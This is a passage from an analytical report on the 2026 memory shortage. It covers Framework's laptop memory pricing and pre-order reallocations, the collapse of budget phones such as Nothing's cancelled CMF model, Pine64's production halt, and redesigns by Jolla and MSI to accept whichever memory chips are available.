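Outsiders can check Framework's prices but not its costs. A PCWorld reporter confirmed the 50% increase by comparing the December prices with an archived copy of the online shop, according to APH Networks' *Framework raises laptop RAM prices 50% as brutal memory crunch grinds on*. The price of Geerling's memory kit supports Framework's claim that it was selling below the market price in mid-December, although the kit was for a desktop PC, so it isn't an exact match. It also suggests that Framework had some room to absorb costs, because Geerling had paid about $3.30 per gigabyte before the shortage, when Framework was charging $5.

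Outsiders can't check Framework's promise to raise prices only as much as its costs. The company hasn't published its invoices or the size of its stock, and the average cost alone doesn't show what it paid for new memory. If its older DDR5 had cost $5 per gigabyte, an average of $10 could mean that half the stock was new and had cost $15, or that five-sixths was new and had cost $11. Customers complained that a graphics module with 12 GB of memory cost $1,199, twice as much as the 8 GB version. PC Gamer reported that Framework told one of them to start a laptop company and see what suppliers would quote, which may well have been a fair answer but gave the customer no way to check the price.

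Framework has also used its pricing to promote itself. In December it criticised Dell for charging $150 (about $9.40 per extra gigabyte) and Apple for charging $400 ($25 per extra gigabyte) to go from 16 GB to 32 GB. By Christmas Framework's own price had passed Dell's, and by March it was well above it. This doesn't mean Framework was overcharging, since its costs had risen and Dell was planning increases of its own, but the comparison was quickly out of date. Patel also has a broader commercial interest in the subject, because his company sells computers to people who want to own and repair them. In a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *PC Industry in Dire Straits*, he argued that cloud computing will always win when it competes with personal devices for scarce parts.

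Even so, the dated prices are useful evidence, because a series in which some prices rise, others stay the same and a few fall would be hard to invent, especially when customers can see the shop's prices for themselves. In March 2026, TechInsights' *ASPs Reach New Heights, Though New Risks Emerge* (2026) cited Framework's increases, along with warnings from the flash company Phison and the drive maker Seagate, as signs of the same shortage.

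The timing of Framework's increases is harder to apply to other companies because it depends so much on inventory. Apple held out until June 2026 and then raised the price of one MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 (18%) within a few days, according to Fortune (2026). The cheaper MacBook Neo went from $599 to $699 (17%). Apple made each increase in one step, and it has far more cash and bargaining power than Framework to help it delay them. When a company raises its prices may reflect its reserves more than the cost of memory that month.

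Memory may also have still been scarce when prices stabilised. Patel told Lon.TV that companies were placing duplicate orders with several suppliers because they didn't know which would deliver, and that nobody knew the real level of supply or demand. If buyers later cancelled some of those orders, prices could have levelled off without any improvement in supply. In April, Framework regarded the pause in DDR5 prices as temporary.

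Framework's DDR5 prices are the least relevant to phone makers. Fairphone and Jolla need LPDDR and flash, which were still getting more expensive for Framework in June. The phone makers also can't ask customers to supply their own memory.

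## February to August 2026: cheap phones and hobbyist devices become too costly to make

The extra cost of memory is hardest to recover on a cheap phone. When memory prices rise, the cost of building a cheap phone goes up by as many dollars as that of an expensive phone with the same amount of memory, but those dollars are a much larger share of the cheap phone's price.

TrendForce found that 8 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage cost nearly 200% more in early 2026 than a year before, according to Saleem's *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone’s BOM*. If a $150 phone and a $900 phone each contained $25 of DRAM and flash, tripling the price of those parts would add $50 to the cost of making each phone. That is a third of the cheaper phone's price and less than 6% of the other's.

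| | $150 phone | $900 phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts cost before | $100 | $400 |
| Memory's share before | 25% | 6% |
| Parts cost after | $150 | $450 |
| Memory's share after | 50% | 17% |
| Rise in parts cost | 50% | 12.5% |
| New price if the maker adds $50 | $200 (up 33%) | $950 (up 6%) |

At its old price, the cheap phone would only cover the cost of its parts, leaving nothing for other costs or profit. The maker of the $900 phone could raise the price by 6%, or keep it the same and earn $50 less on each phone.

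The example understates the effect on expensive phones, which usually have more memory. VietNamNet's *Cheap smartphones face extinction as memory costs surge* describes a flagship with 16 GB of DRAM and 512 GB of flash, in which DRAM makes up 23% of the manufacturing cost and flash 18%. If the $900 phone had started with $75 of memory, a tripling of the memory cost would have added $150, and the phone's price would have to rise by 17%, which is still only half the percentage increase for the cheap phone.

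In December 2025, Counterpoint estimated the rise in parts costs at 25% for low-end phones, 15% for mid-range ones and 10% for high-end ones, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices skyrocketing could see smartphone build costs also rocketing up 25%*. By the second quarter of 2026, the year-on-year increases were 70%, 52% and nearly 50%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026). Almost all of the low-end increase came from memory. Makers of high-end phones also faced higher costs, but they had more margin to give up and customers who cared less about price.

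### Estimates of memory's share of parts cost

Published estimates of memory's share of a phone's parts cost range from 10% to more than 64%, depending on the date, the kind of phone and the firm making the estimate. Saleem quotes TrendForce as saying that memory historically accounted for 10% to 15% and had reached 30% to 40% by early 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* groups phones by wholesale price and specifies the memory in each group. The research firm Omdia gives the highest figures in *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%*, and Android Authority reproduces an earlier Omdia figure for comparison.

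| Period | Estimate from | Phones | Memory's share | Includes storage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shortage | TrendForce, in Saleem | Phones in general | 10–15% | Apparently |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Omdia, in Android Authority | Under $400 | 32% | Apparently |
| December 2025 | IDC | Mid-range | 15–20% | Not specified |
| December 2025 | IDC | Flagship | 10–15% | Not specified |
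| First quarter of 2026 | TrendForce, in Saleem | Phones in general | 30–40% | Apparently |
| First quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Under $200 wholesale | 43% | Yes |
| First quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | $400–600 wholesale | 25% | Yes |
| First quarter of 2026 | Omdia | Under $400 | Nearly 60% | Apparently |
| First quarter of 2026 | Omdia | Under $99 | Over 64% | Apparently |
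| Second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Mid-range | 40% | Apparently |

Omdia published its 64% figure in July, but it covers only January to March. Phone memory prices then rose by more than 80% in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint.

TrendForce and Omdia seem to agree on how much memory prices rose, but differ on how much of a phone's cost was memory before the rise. If memory triples in price and nothing else changes, a starting share of 10% to 15% becomes 25% to 35%, not far from TrendForce's 30% to 40%. A starting share of 32% becomes 59%, which is Omdia's figure. Omdia was looking at cheaper phones, which explains part of the gap, although 32% still looks high beside IDC's estimate for mid-range phones a few months later.

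Counterpoint's figures for the cheapest phones imply much the same share as Omdia's, one quarter later. If memory made up 43% of the parts cost and then rose by 80%, its new share would be

0.43 × 1.8 ÷ (0.43 × 1.8 + 0.57) ≈ 58%

Fairphone's chief executive gave a similar figure in September. HotHardware's *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?* (2026) relays a Chinese report that also put the share at 60% for entry-level phones. That report deserves little weight because it credits Micron and SK Hynix with 90% of the world's DRAM, which leaves at most 10% for Samsung.

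### Orders without a price

Some small companies couldn't calculate these costs in advance. The contract manufacturer Foxconn builds Light's minimalist phones. Light's chief executive, Kaiwei Tang, told Johnson in March that Foxconn had explained the new terms a couple of months earlier. Light could order memory, but would learn the price only on the day it shipped. Tang compared this to trading stock. Light could still turn the memory down, but the supplier would then sell it to the next company in a long queue.

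A small company can refuse a price that is too high, but then it has no memory for its phones. For example, a company might plan 10,000 phones with $40 of memory in each, then find on shipping day that the memory costs $60 per phone. Accepting would cost it an extra $200,000. If it refused, it would have screens, batteries and cameras for 10,000 phones but no phones to sell, and the next offer might be worse.

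Xiaomi's communications director, Angus Ng, suggested that the company could sell more mid-range and entry-level phones to bring down the cost of each. A company of Light's size can't do that, and it doesn't seem to have been enough for Xiaomi. By July, Omdia listed Xiaomi, Transsion, OPPO, vivo and Honor among the companies that had raised prices significantly just to keep a thin margin.

Makers of cheap phones also struggled to replace the older memory that suppliers were phasing out. A spokesperson for Coosea, the Chinese company behind koobee phones, said in December 2025 that many low-end and mid-range phone processors work only with LPDDR4X or older memory, according to TrendForce. Switching to LPDDR5 would require a newer processor and usually a new circuit board. By June 2026 suppliers had stopped or sharply cut production of LPDDR4X, and TrendForce's *Smartphone Market Bulletin*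 (2026) described a supply crisis for low-end and mid-range phones.

### Savings on screens, cameras and memory

Before cancelling a phone, a manufacturer can try to save money on its other parts. Omdia found Chinese companies going back to simpler LTPS screens in some high-end models, which saves $3 to $5 per phone but gives up the LTPO screen's ability to save power by refreshing more slowly. A maker can also use smaller camera sensors or fewer cameras, or keep the previous generation of processor, which could cut costs by 30% to 40%. In the second quarter, Counterpoint Research saw fewer mid-range phones with the better processors and cameras.

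Notebookcheck listed other compromises that successors to mid-range phones such as the Samsung Galaxy A56 might make, including plastic frames, slower 90 Hz screens with a camera notch, and a microSD slot so that owners could add storage themselves. None of these were announced plans.

None of this helps much at the bottom of the market. A $100 phone has no LTPO screen or flagship processor to downgrade, and its maker has already cut the cost of nearly every part. The only large saving left is to use less memory. PhoneArena's *Are mid-range phones about to drop from 12 GB to 8 GB* reported a forecast that low-end phones could go back to 4 GB of DRAM and that more expensive ones might settle at 8 GB. The average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB, a gigabyte more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in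 December 2025* (2026).

In the $150 phone described above, memory costs $75 after the price rise. If DRAM makes up 56% of that, as in Counterpoint's mid-range example for early 2026, the DRAM costs $42. Halving it would save about $21, or two-fifths of the $50 increase. The actual saving would probably be a little smaller, since low-capacity chips tend to cost more per gigabyte.

Going back to 4G would save money on the modem and radio parts, but it wouldn't solve the memory problem, because some of the processors Coosea described, which need the scarce older memory, are 4G models. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, faces the same problem with its plan to trial $40 4G phones in six African countries. *RAMaggedon* (Price, 2026) reports that the GSMA has acknowledged that memory prices make a price of $30 to $40 increasingly hard to reach.

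Price adds that a phone with too little memory for updates or basic apps may be useless to its buyer. He recommends financing as the solution, and his company, Trustonic, has a commercial interest in phone financing. But his objection to underpowered phones is a good one, and it limits how far manufacturers can cut memory.

### Nothing cancels its budget phone

Nothing, a London company, sells its cheapest phones under the CMF brand. On 19 June 2026 its co-founder Akis Evangelidis announced on X that CMF would not launch a phone that year. He wrote that Nothing had been working on a successor to the CMF Phone 2 Pro but couldn't make one that felt like "a genuine step forward at a price that makes sense for CMF", according to Android Central's *RAM ruins a Pro*. The press called the cancelled model the CMF Phone 3 Pro, a name Nothing never announced, according to tbreak's *Nothing Cancels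 Its Next CMF Phone for 2026 as RAM Costs Soar*.

Nothing's Phone 2 Pro went on sale in India in April 2025 for Rs 18,999, or about $200, with 8 GB of DRAM and 128 GB of storage. Evangelidis said the same phone would cost Rs 30,000 to Rs 35,000 if Nothing launched it now, according to Android Authority's *Rising RAM prices claims its latest casualty*, which is an increase of 58% to 84%.

The new price converts to between $318 and $370. TweakTown's *Nothing has cancelled the CMF Phone 2 Pro's successor* mentions it alongside the phone's American price of $279, but the right comparison is with the Indian price, which shows a much larger increase.

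Carl Pei, Nothing's chief executive, said memory had become the most expensive component in a phone and made up around half of the hardware cost. Memory for the Phone 4a, which Nothing launched in March, doubled in cost between development and launch and doubled again by June. If memory is now half of that phone's parts cost and the other parts cost the same as before, memory was about 20% of the total during development, and the total has risen by 60%. This fits the lower end of Evangelidis's range.

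The company did not cancel its more expensive Nothing phones. Notebookcheck points out that these phones have more room for a price increase or cheaper hardware. CMF also kept working on other kinds of products.

Nothing may still use its work on the CMF phone. In late May, leaks had described a delayed phone with a Qualcomm Snapdragon 7s Gen 4 processor and a 50-megapixel camera. After the announcement, the leaker Yogesh Brar claimed that existing CMF phone projects had moved to the main Nothing brand, and Android Authority speculated that one of them would become the Nothing Phone 4. If Brar was right, the phone could still come out, but probably at too high a price for someone with $200 to spend. Nothing also removed CMF phones from its shop, according to T3's *We were hoping for a new CMF Phone*, which leaves that buyer with even fewer options.

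### Pine64 stops making Linux devices

Pine64 had stopped production months earlier. Its *FOSDEM 2026 Update* (24 March 2026) said the DRAM shortage would affect the PineTab2 tablet, the PineNote e-reader and the PinePhone, and that production had stopped for the time being because TL Lim, who founded the company's shop, did not want to raise prices significantly. The shop would sell its remaining stock.

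In August Pine64 posted on Mastodon that it had no plans to make more Linux devices in the near future because of the shortage of DRAM and eMMC, according to It's FOSS's *PINE64 is Halting its Linux Hardware Line*. (eMMC is a cheap kind of flash storage with a controller built into the same chip.) The halt also covers the company's single-board computers. Production will not resume before mid-2027, and whether it resumes after that depends on prices. Pine64 expected the last PineNotes and PineTab2s to sell out in about three months.

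It's FOSS blames AI in its headline, though the article notes that Pine64 never mentions AI. The connection is still reasonable, particularly for eMMC. TrendForce reported in April, according to Tom's Hardware, that eMMC and UFS (the faster storage in better phones) had the tightest supply of any flash products, because manufacturers can use the same capacity to make far more profitable SSDs for data centres.

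Pine64 had little protection against this because it sells its hardware close to cost. If a company earns $5 on a tablet and the memory goes up by $20, it loses $15 on every tablet until it raises the price. Pine64 could probably have raised prices and kept making at least some products, but Lim chose not to.

Its PineTime smartwatch, PineVoice speaker and Pinecil soldering iron stayed in production. They run on microcontrollers, simple processors with a small amount of memory built in, so they don't need the same DRAM and eMMC chips. Work also continued on a new watch, the PineTime Pro.

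The shortage is only one reason why there is no PinePhone 2. In its March post, Pine64 also says that another phone would be too risky financially, because people who want Linux on a phone now tend to install it on used Android phones, which are cheaper and more powerful. Community members at the conference had discussed a processor and a 5G modem for a new model, but nobody had settled on either. So cheaper memory might not be enough to bring the phone back. Some enthusiasts would miss it, because the PinePhone is one of the few phones whose owners can replace both the modem's software and the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system.

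### Small makers that carried on

According to Tom's Hardware, Raspberry Pi kept raising the prices of its newer boards and added a 3 GB version of the Raspberry Pi 4, which lets customers pay for less memory. Raspberry Pi is much larger than Pine64 and had years of stock for some of its old boards, so it had choices that Pine64 lacked. But the main difference seems to be that Raspberry Pi was willing to raise its prices.

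MNT, a small Berlin company that makes open-source laptops, had sold its new laptop, the Reform Next, through a crowdfunding campaign, in which backers pay before production. In March, MNT (2026) told them that it had made the "painful decision" to break a promise about the capacity of their SSDs because memory and storage prices had risen sharply. Since the backers had already paid, changing the specification was one of the few ways left to limit the financial damage.

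By May, the processor modules for MNT's laptops had also become more expensive, and some were hard to get. The company began designing an inexpensive adapter so that it could use modules from Raspberry Pi and another manufacturer, Radxa. MNT expected this to ease the delays.

The OrangePi Neo, a handheld games console that runs Manjaro Linux, didn't reach production. Philip Müller, who leads the Manjaro project, wrote that it was "on ice" because of the price of DDR5 and SSDs, according to GamingOnLinux's *The OrangePi Neo gaming handheld with Manjaro Linux is now on ice* (2026). The device had already passed European and American certification, but in August it still had no launch date.

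### The fall in budget phone sales

The biggest manufacturers were also leaving the bottom of the market. In March, Omdia's *Global Smartphone Shipments to Fall 7% in 2026* forecast that shipments of phones under $100 would fall by nearly 31% over the year. But IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, published on 26 August, reported that shipments in that price range had fallen by almost 60% in the second quarter, and predicted a faster fall in the second half of the year.

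Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, by IDC's count. A 31% fall would mean about 54 million fewer phones, and a 60% fall over the whole year about 104 million fewer.

Omdia forecast a fall of more than 22% in 2026 for phones under $400, and growth of 5.7% for phones above that price. Part of this difference comes from price rises. If a company raises the price of a phone from $380 to $430, the phone moves from the shrinking group to the growing one, even if just as many people buy it. The same happens at $100. Some people will have paid $120 for a basic phone, so the 60% fall overstates how many went without one.

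Memory wasn't the only cause of the decline. In the United States, sales of budget phones fell by 64% in the second quarter, but Counterpoint also blamed the cost of petrol and other goods for weak demand, according to Notebookcheck. (This 64% has nothing to do with Omdia's estimate of memory's share of parts cost.)

IDC declared that the era of cheap smartphones was over. Omdia was a little more cautious, but it also expected phones under $100 to remain too expensive to make for their prices to fall meaningfully, even if memory prices started to ease in 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone market shifts towards premium devices* (2026).

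Earlier memory shortages ended in gluts and collapsing prices. If that happened again, someone would probably make a $90 phone. But manufacturers don't seem to be planning for another glut soon. By November, eight of the nine major phone brands had reportedly lowered their shipment targets for 2027, and Gizchina's *Cheap Phones at Risk as Brands Cut Their 2027 Targets* (2026) predicted that cheap models would be affected first.

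## March to September 2026: boards and laptops redesigned to accept whichever memory is available

Manufacturers that stayed in production could still lose months if one memory part ran out, even if similar parts were on sale. To prepare for this, Jolla designed two circuit boards for the same phone, and Framework approved parts from more suppliers. These changes gave both companies more sources of memory, but the engineering work is hard to pay for with small sales.

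### Why one soldered chip can't simply replace another

A phone's memory chip has a grid of solder balls on its underside, and each ball has to meet a copper pad on the circuit board. Engineers call the pattern of pads the footprint. One common combined package has 297 balls, while a common LPDDR5 chip has 315 and a typical flash chip has 153. A factory can't solder one in another's place, even if they hold the same amount of data.

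The wiring between the memory and the processor is just as specific. LPDDR5 at 6,400 million transfers per second allows about 156 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for each bit, and a signal travels roughly 23 mm along a circuit board in that time. If one data wire is 2 mm longer than its neighbours, its bits arrive about 13 picoseconds late, a delay of more than 8% of the time available. Engineers therefore match the lengths of the wires, keep them away from sources of interference and simulate the result. Moving the memory by a few millimetres can require them to repeat much of this work.

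Different generations of memory also need different voltages. LPDDR4X uses 0.6 volts on its data lines and LPDDR5 uses 0.5. The power chip has to supply the right voltages in the right order, and the processor needs a controller for that type of memory, so makers of cheap phones could not just switch from LPDDR4X to LPDDR5.

The startup software also has to be configured for each new memory chip. When a phone starts, its DRAM doesn't work yet, so the processor runs a small program from its own built-in memory. The program sets the DRAM's capacity and timing, then sends test patterns back and forth to fine-tune the signal on each wire. Without the right settings, the phone may not start at all, or it may start normally and crash unpredictably weeks later. To catch such faults, engineers run devices for days in hot and cold conditions, at slightly high and slightly low voltages. They have to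 repeat these tests for every chip they want to use.

The easiest memory chip to substitute is one with the same footprint and voltages as the old one, but even that takes work. Raspberry Pi's *PCN 47* (2026), a notice to customers of its Compute Module 5 (a small computer board that other companies build into their products), lists 13 alternative memory chips from six manufacturers. None required a mechanical or electrical change, but Raspberry Pi still had to test each one, and boards with the new chips need firmware from 5 May 2026 or later. The company announced the first alternative in February, one more in April, two in May and nine in July.

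Raspberry Pi plans to keep using all of these chips, so it can buy whichever is available. It can also spread the cost of testing over a very large number of boards, which a company like Jolla can't do.

### Jolla's two boards

WinFuture reports that Jolla developed two versions of its phone's main board so that it can switch between a combined package and separate memory chips. This is a much bigger change than approving a second supplier, because the two versions need different footprints and wiring. The connectors for the screen, battery and cameras have to be in the same place on both boards so that both fit the same case.

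The second board lets Jolla keep building phones when the combined package runs out, or switch to separate chips when they are cheaper. Separate chips also let Jolla choose the DRAM and the flash independently. A supplier may, for example, have plenty of combined packages with 8 GB of DRAM and 128 GB of flash but none with 8 GB and 256 GB. If Jolla buys the chips separately, it can pair 8 GB of DRAM with whatever flash it finds.

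The second board gives limited protection against a general shortage, because manufacturers make combined packages from the same kinds of DRAM and flash that they sell separately. It is most useful when a supplier has made too few of a particular package or has promised them all to another customer.

Designing a second board also costs a small company more per phone. Suppose the board costs €150,000 to design, test and certify. Spread over the 13,000 phones in Jolla's first five batches, that is about €11.50 per phone. A company that sold a million phones would pay 15 cents for each. But a batch of 2,000 phones at €649 brings in about €1.3 million including VAT, and Jolla would have to wait for part of that money, or refund it, if it couldn't get the memory. In a year like 2026, €150,000 would be a reasonable price to reduce that risk.

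A company also needs control over its hardware to redesign the board. Jolla's previous phone, the C2, used hardware from the Turkish company Reeder. Jolla stopped reordering the C2 because of memory prices and delivery times, and assured customers that Reeder had no part in the new phone.

### Selling phones in batches

Jolla sells its phones in batches and decides how much memory to offer in each one. The first three batches, which Jolla (2026) put at 10,000 phones in total, all had 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage. The next batch cost €649 and had only 8 GB of DRAM, and the one after that had half the storage for the same price.

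| Batch | Phones offered | Price including VAT | Standard memory | Upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-order batches 1 to 3 | About 10,000 | €499 in batch 1, €549 in batch 2 | 12 GB / 256 GB | None |
| September 2026 | 1,000 | €649 | 8 GB / 256 GB | 12 GB of DRAM for €50 |
| Second September batch | 2,000 | €649 | 8 GB / 128 GB | 12 GB / 256 GB for €100 |

The upgrades give some idea of what Jolla charges for each kind of memory. In the first September batch, 4 GB of extra DRAM cost €50, or €12.50 per gigabyte. Jolla's *Memory and Storage Upgrade* for the next batch cost €100 and added 128 GB of flash to the same 4 GB of DRAM. If the DRAM still accounted for €50 of that, the flash cost about 39 cents per gigabyte. The DRAM price is close to what Framework was charging for DDR5 in the spring. These are retail prices, and Jolla hasn't published what it pays for the memory.

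Selling in batches reduces how much money Jolla has to tie up in memory. It bought the first chips, made by SK Hynix, at the end of January, according to a Jolla statement that a customer quoted on its forum. The first buyers received their phones on 8 July, more than five months later. If the memory cost €60 per phone, buying enough for 10,000 phones would have tied up €600,000 for that period, compared with €120,000 for a batch of 2,000.

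Customers' early payments also help Jolla pay for the parts. Customers in the second September batch paid a €99 deposit when they ordered, and Jolla planned to collect the rest by the end of July, about two months before delivery at the end of September. Paying this early carries some risk for customers, although Jolla allows cancellations and refunds the deposit. Jolla received 2,305 orders for the 2,000 phones in the batch.

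The same customer who quoted Jolla's statement asked how the company could deliver every pre-order at the advertised price when memory costs were rising quickly. Jolla had fixed the prices of the early batches before it knew what all the parts would cost. For later batches, it could find out what memory was available and set the specification before taking orders.

Even so, Jolla did not always choose the right memory. The 128 GB version was supposed to be the economical one, but Jolla announced in *Sailfish Community News, September 10, 2026* (2026) that the combined package with 8 GB and 128 GB was in short supply and would probably remain so. The 8 GB and 256 GB package was easier to get in the quantities it needed, so Jolla made 256 GB the minimum, began phasing out the smaller version, and added €30 to the price of the 8 GB and 256 GB phone from 21 September. The 12 GB version did not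 change.

Buyers of the cheapest phone would now have to take twice as much storage. Some would probably have preferred to save the €30, since the phone has a slot for a memory card.

### A price that stopped rising in March

Jolla also reported that the price of its combined package peaked in late March and then held, although forecasts had suggested it would double. This is surprising because Counterpoint found that phone memory prices rose by more than 80% in the second quarter.

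Both could be right, because small companies often pay something closer to the spot price, which rises before contract prices do. Suppose a large company paid $30 for a package in the first quarter and $54 in the second, an increase of 80%. A small company that was already paying $55 in March would see no increase and would still be paying slightly more than the large one. Jolla hasn't disclosed its prices, so this is only one possible explanation. A company that buys a few thousand packages at a time also may not be representative of the wider market.

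If Jolla had believed the forecast and bought a year's supply in March, it would have paid the highest price for memory it didn't yet need. In September it still described the market as volatile and short of supply, but noted that price increases had begun to cool.

### MSI's laptop with DDR4 or DDR5

Larger companies have looked for similar flexibility. The Taiwanese computer maker MSI has a new laptop that comes with DDR4 or DDR5, according to a WinFuture headline that credits the shortage with making manufacturers creative.

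Supporting two types of memory is easier on a laptop than on a phone because a laptop's memory can sit in slots, but DDR4 and DDR5 modules are not interchangeable. A DDR4 laptop module has 260 contacts and runs at 1.2 volts. A DDR5 module has 262 contacts, runs at 1.1 volts and has its notch in a different place, so it won't fit in a DDR4 slot. To support both, a manufacturer needs a processor that can control either type, as some Intel processors can, and either two versions of the board or one board with both kinds of slot.

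DDR4 appeals to buyers mainly because many already own some. Someone replacing a five-year-old laptop might be able to move its memory into the new one. New DDR4 is less appealing because its price rose above DDR5's in 2025. A design that accepts either type becomes more valuable if the cheaper type keeps changing, but it doesn't help much if both are scarce.

### More suppliers for Framework's storage

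SSDs are the easiest memory product to replace with another brand because they use a standard slot and standard commands. A drive from one company will usually work in a computer designed around another's. Framework still tests each model for performance, power use and stability, since a drive that drains the battery or fails to wake from sleep would cause trouble for years.

By May 2026 Framework was testing Adata and Phison drives for its ready-built computers, and in June it began looking for alternatives to Sandisk for the DIY models as well. It soon approved an Adata drive for the Laptop 13 Pro, and the 1 TB version cost less than the 500 GB version of the previous drive. Customers who had ordered 500 GB got twice the storage at a lower price.

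Having more suppliers also lets a buyer avoid some price increases, because prices don't all move together. In July, Framework lowered its prices for one 8 TB drive and one 1 TB drive but raised them for another 1 TB drive and a 4 TB drive.

Framework had more trouble keeping its 250 GB Storage Expansion Card in production, and stopped making it in June. Framework builds the card itself from raw flash chips, so it can't use another company's finished drive instead. Its supplier had warned in April that costs for both the 250 GB and 1 TB cards would probably rise substantially. Framework kept selling the 250 GB cards it had already made and hoped to restart production if it found another source of flash.

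### The LPCAMM2 shortage

Framework's most serious problem involved LPCAMM2, the type of memory used in its Laptop 13 Pro. LPCAMM2 was supposed to combine the low power use of phone memory with the convenience of a removable module. Framework had taken pre-orders for the laptop with 16, 32 or 64 GB of memory, and had promised customers the product they ordered at the price they had agreed to.

Framework expected its LPCAMM2 costs to rise by a low-to-mid double-digit percentage in the third quarter, but its supplier asked for more than twice what Framework had paid for its existing stock. On 22 July, Patel told customers that absorbing the increase would put the company's ability to operate at "real financial risk".

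Framework had enough modules for every existing pre-order, but too few of the larger ones. It therefore divided them up in stages:

- People who had ordered 64 GB kept it if they were in the first four batches of laptops or the first seven batches of mainboards (the main circuit board, which Framework also sells separately). Everyone after that got 32 GB, at the original 32 GB price.
- The remaining 32 GB modules went to people who had ordered that size for a DIY laptop or a mainboard, up to the same batches. Later customers got 16 GB, at the original 16 GB price.
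- Ready-built laptops with 32 GB kept their memory, because Framework did not yet offer that model with 16 GB.

A shortage of large modules can affect more customers than there are missing modules. Suppose a company has 20 orders for 64 GB, 60 for 32 GB and 20 for 16 GB, but its stock is 10 modules of 64 GB, 50 of 32 GB and 40 of 16 GB. Ten people who ordered 64 GB get 32 GB instead. That leaves 40 modules for the 60 people who ordered 32 GB, so 20 of them have to accept 16 GB. The company is short of ten 64 GB modules and ten 32 GB modules, but 30 customers get less memory than they ordered.

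Framework broke its promise to deliver the product that people had ordered, although nobody paid the original price of a large module and received a small one. Someone who bought a laptop with 64 GB to run several virtual machines might not have wanted one with 32 GB at any price. Customers could cancel for a refund, but other laptops had also become more expensive by then.

Framework nearly doubled its prices for 32 GB and 64 GB modules overnight for new customers (Freedman, 2026, *Framework nearly doubles memory pricing for 32GB, 64GB Laptop 13 Pro overnight*). The company said that even these prices were below its new costs. Prices based on its weighted average cost would also be below the new costs while some older, cheaper modules remained in stock. Framework left the 16 GB price unchanged for the time being.

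On 8 September Framework announced that it had found a limited number of 32 GB and 64 GB modules from Micron at a lower cost, and it reduced its prices, though not to their original level. Customers who had paid the July price and already received their laptops got an automatic refund of the difference. Framework also lowered the price for customers in batches up to 10 who were still waiting, and let them change their order to 32 GB or 64 GB. Customers whose DIY laptops had already shipped could ask to swap the module, with free return shipping for the old one.

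Three weeks later Framework received more modules at the same price and extended the reduction to all remaining pre-orders and new customers. It warned that the price would rise again if it couldn't find more modules at that price.

The refunds are good evidence that Framework meant its promise to lower prices when its costs fell, especially since it could have kept the money without anyone outside the company knowing about the cheaper shipment. But someone whose order had gone from 64 GB to 32 GB in July could now get 64 GB again only at a higher price than they had first agreed to.

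### How much modular design helps

Removable memory helped Framework through this episode. All three module sizes fit the same mainboard, so the company could give each customer whatever size it had and keep shipping laptops. If it had soldered the memory, it would have had to decide how many boards to build with each amount of memory before it knew which chips it could get. It also couldn't have offered anyone more memory in September without replacing the whole board.

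Modular memory can also be reused. Framework's customers can move DDR5 modules from an old computer to a new one, which costs them nothing and leaves the new modules for someone else. This works best for standard parts that manufacturers have sold in large numbers. The old and new computers must use the same generation of memory, so owners of Framework's first laptops, which used DDR4, can't move their modules to a current model.

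LPCAMM2 offers few of these advantages so far because only a small number of laptops have used it. Hardly anyone has a spare module, and few are sold second-hand. Someone who received 16 GB in July could upgrade later, but would probably have to buy a new module at whatever price Framework or another shop charged.

Framework also had fewer sellers to choose from for LPCAMM2 than for DDR5. It gets DDR5 modules from Micron, from distributors and from module makers such as Adata, which buys chips from all three big manufacturers. In the July update, Framework's costs rose for 16 GB DDR5 modules but fell for 48 GB ones. For LPCAMM2, Framework referred to a single unnamed supplier, and one new quote disrupted the whole pre-order queue.

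The module's rarity may not be the only reason for the increase. LPCAMM2 uses the same kind of LPDDR5X chips as AI servers, and the soldered LPDDR5X in Framework's desktop had also risen in price every month from January to June. But Framework had presumably allowed for that trend in its forecast, and the supplier's price was far higher than forecast. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by only 13% to 18% in the same quarter. The small number of suppliers probably made the increase worse.

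A modular design protects a small company best when the module is a common type that many companies make and many people own. A new type may improve the laptop but still leave the laptop's maker almost as dependent on one supplier as a soldered chip would. That could change if more laptops adopt LPCAMM2, but in 2026 Framework had to bear the risk of adopting it early.

Phones have no memory slots, so reusing their memory means removing chips from old circuit boards. Commodore, which has revived the name of the 1980s computer company, did this openly with its Callback 8020 flip phone. In June it cut the phone's price by $100 to $399, partly by fitting recycled memory as standard (James, 2026, *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100*). Customers could pay extra for new chips. Some of the saving also came from no longer including earphones. Jolla, by contrast, tests samples from its deliveries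 to make sure the chips are new.

### Orders with no price, date or quantity

Flexible designs only help if manufacturers can get memory at all. Framework places early orders to secure a place in the queue, but it can't cancel them, and they have no fixed price, delivery date or quantity. Other small manufacturers also order months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

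These terms are stricter than Light's, which let it turn the memory down on the day it shipped. Framework has to take what arrives.

Suppose a company orders 5,000 modules, expecting to pay $400 each, but the supplier delivers only 3,000 and charges $500. If the company has already sold its laptops at prices based on $400, it has to absorb the extra $300,000, and 2,000 customers are still waiting while the processors, screens and batteries for their laptops sit in a warehouse. If all 5,000 modules arrive at $500 but customers have stopped buying, the company owes $2.5 million for memory it can't use.

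Suppliers have reason to insist on these terms, since they can't plan production around the duplicate orders that Patel described, which customers may withdraw. A ban on cancellation makes over-ordering expensive. It also moves nearly all the risk to the buyer.

The largest customers can get better terms by promising to buy for longer. *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up* (Barr, 2026) reports that Micron has signed five-year deals worth billions of dollars with major technology companies. A small company can't offer such a commitment, so accepting an unknown price is one of the few ways it can make its order more attractive.

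Framework's blind orders help to explain why its July increase was so damaging, because the company had fixed its customers' prices but not its own costs. Jolla's later batches reduce this problem because the company can choose the memory before it opens sales, although it then has fewer phones to sell at any one time.

### Chinese memory and its obstacles

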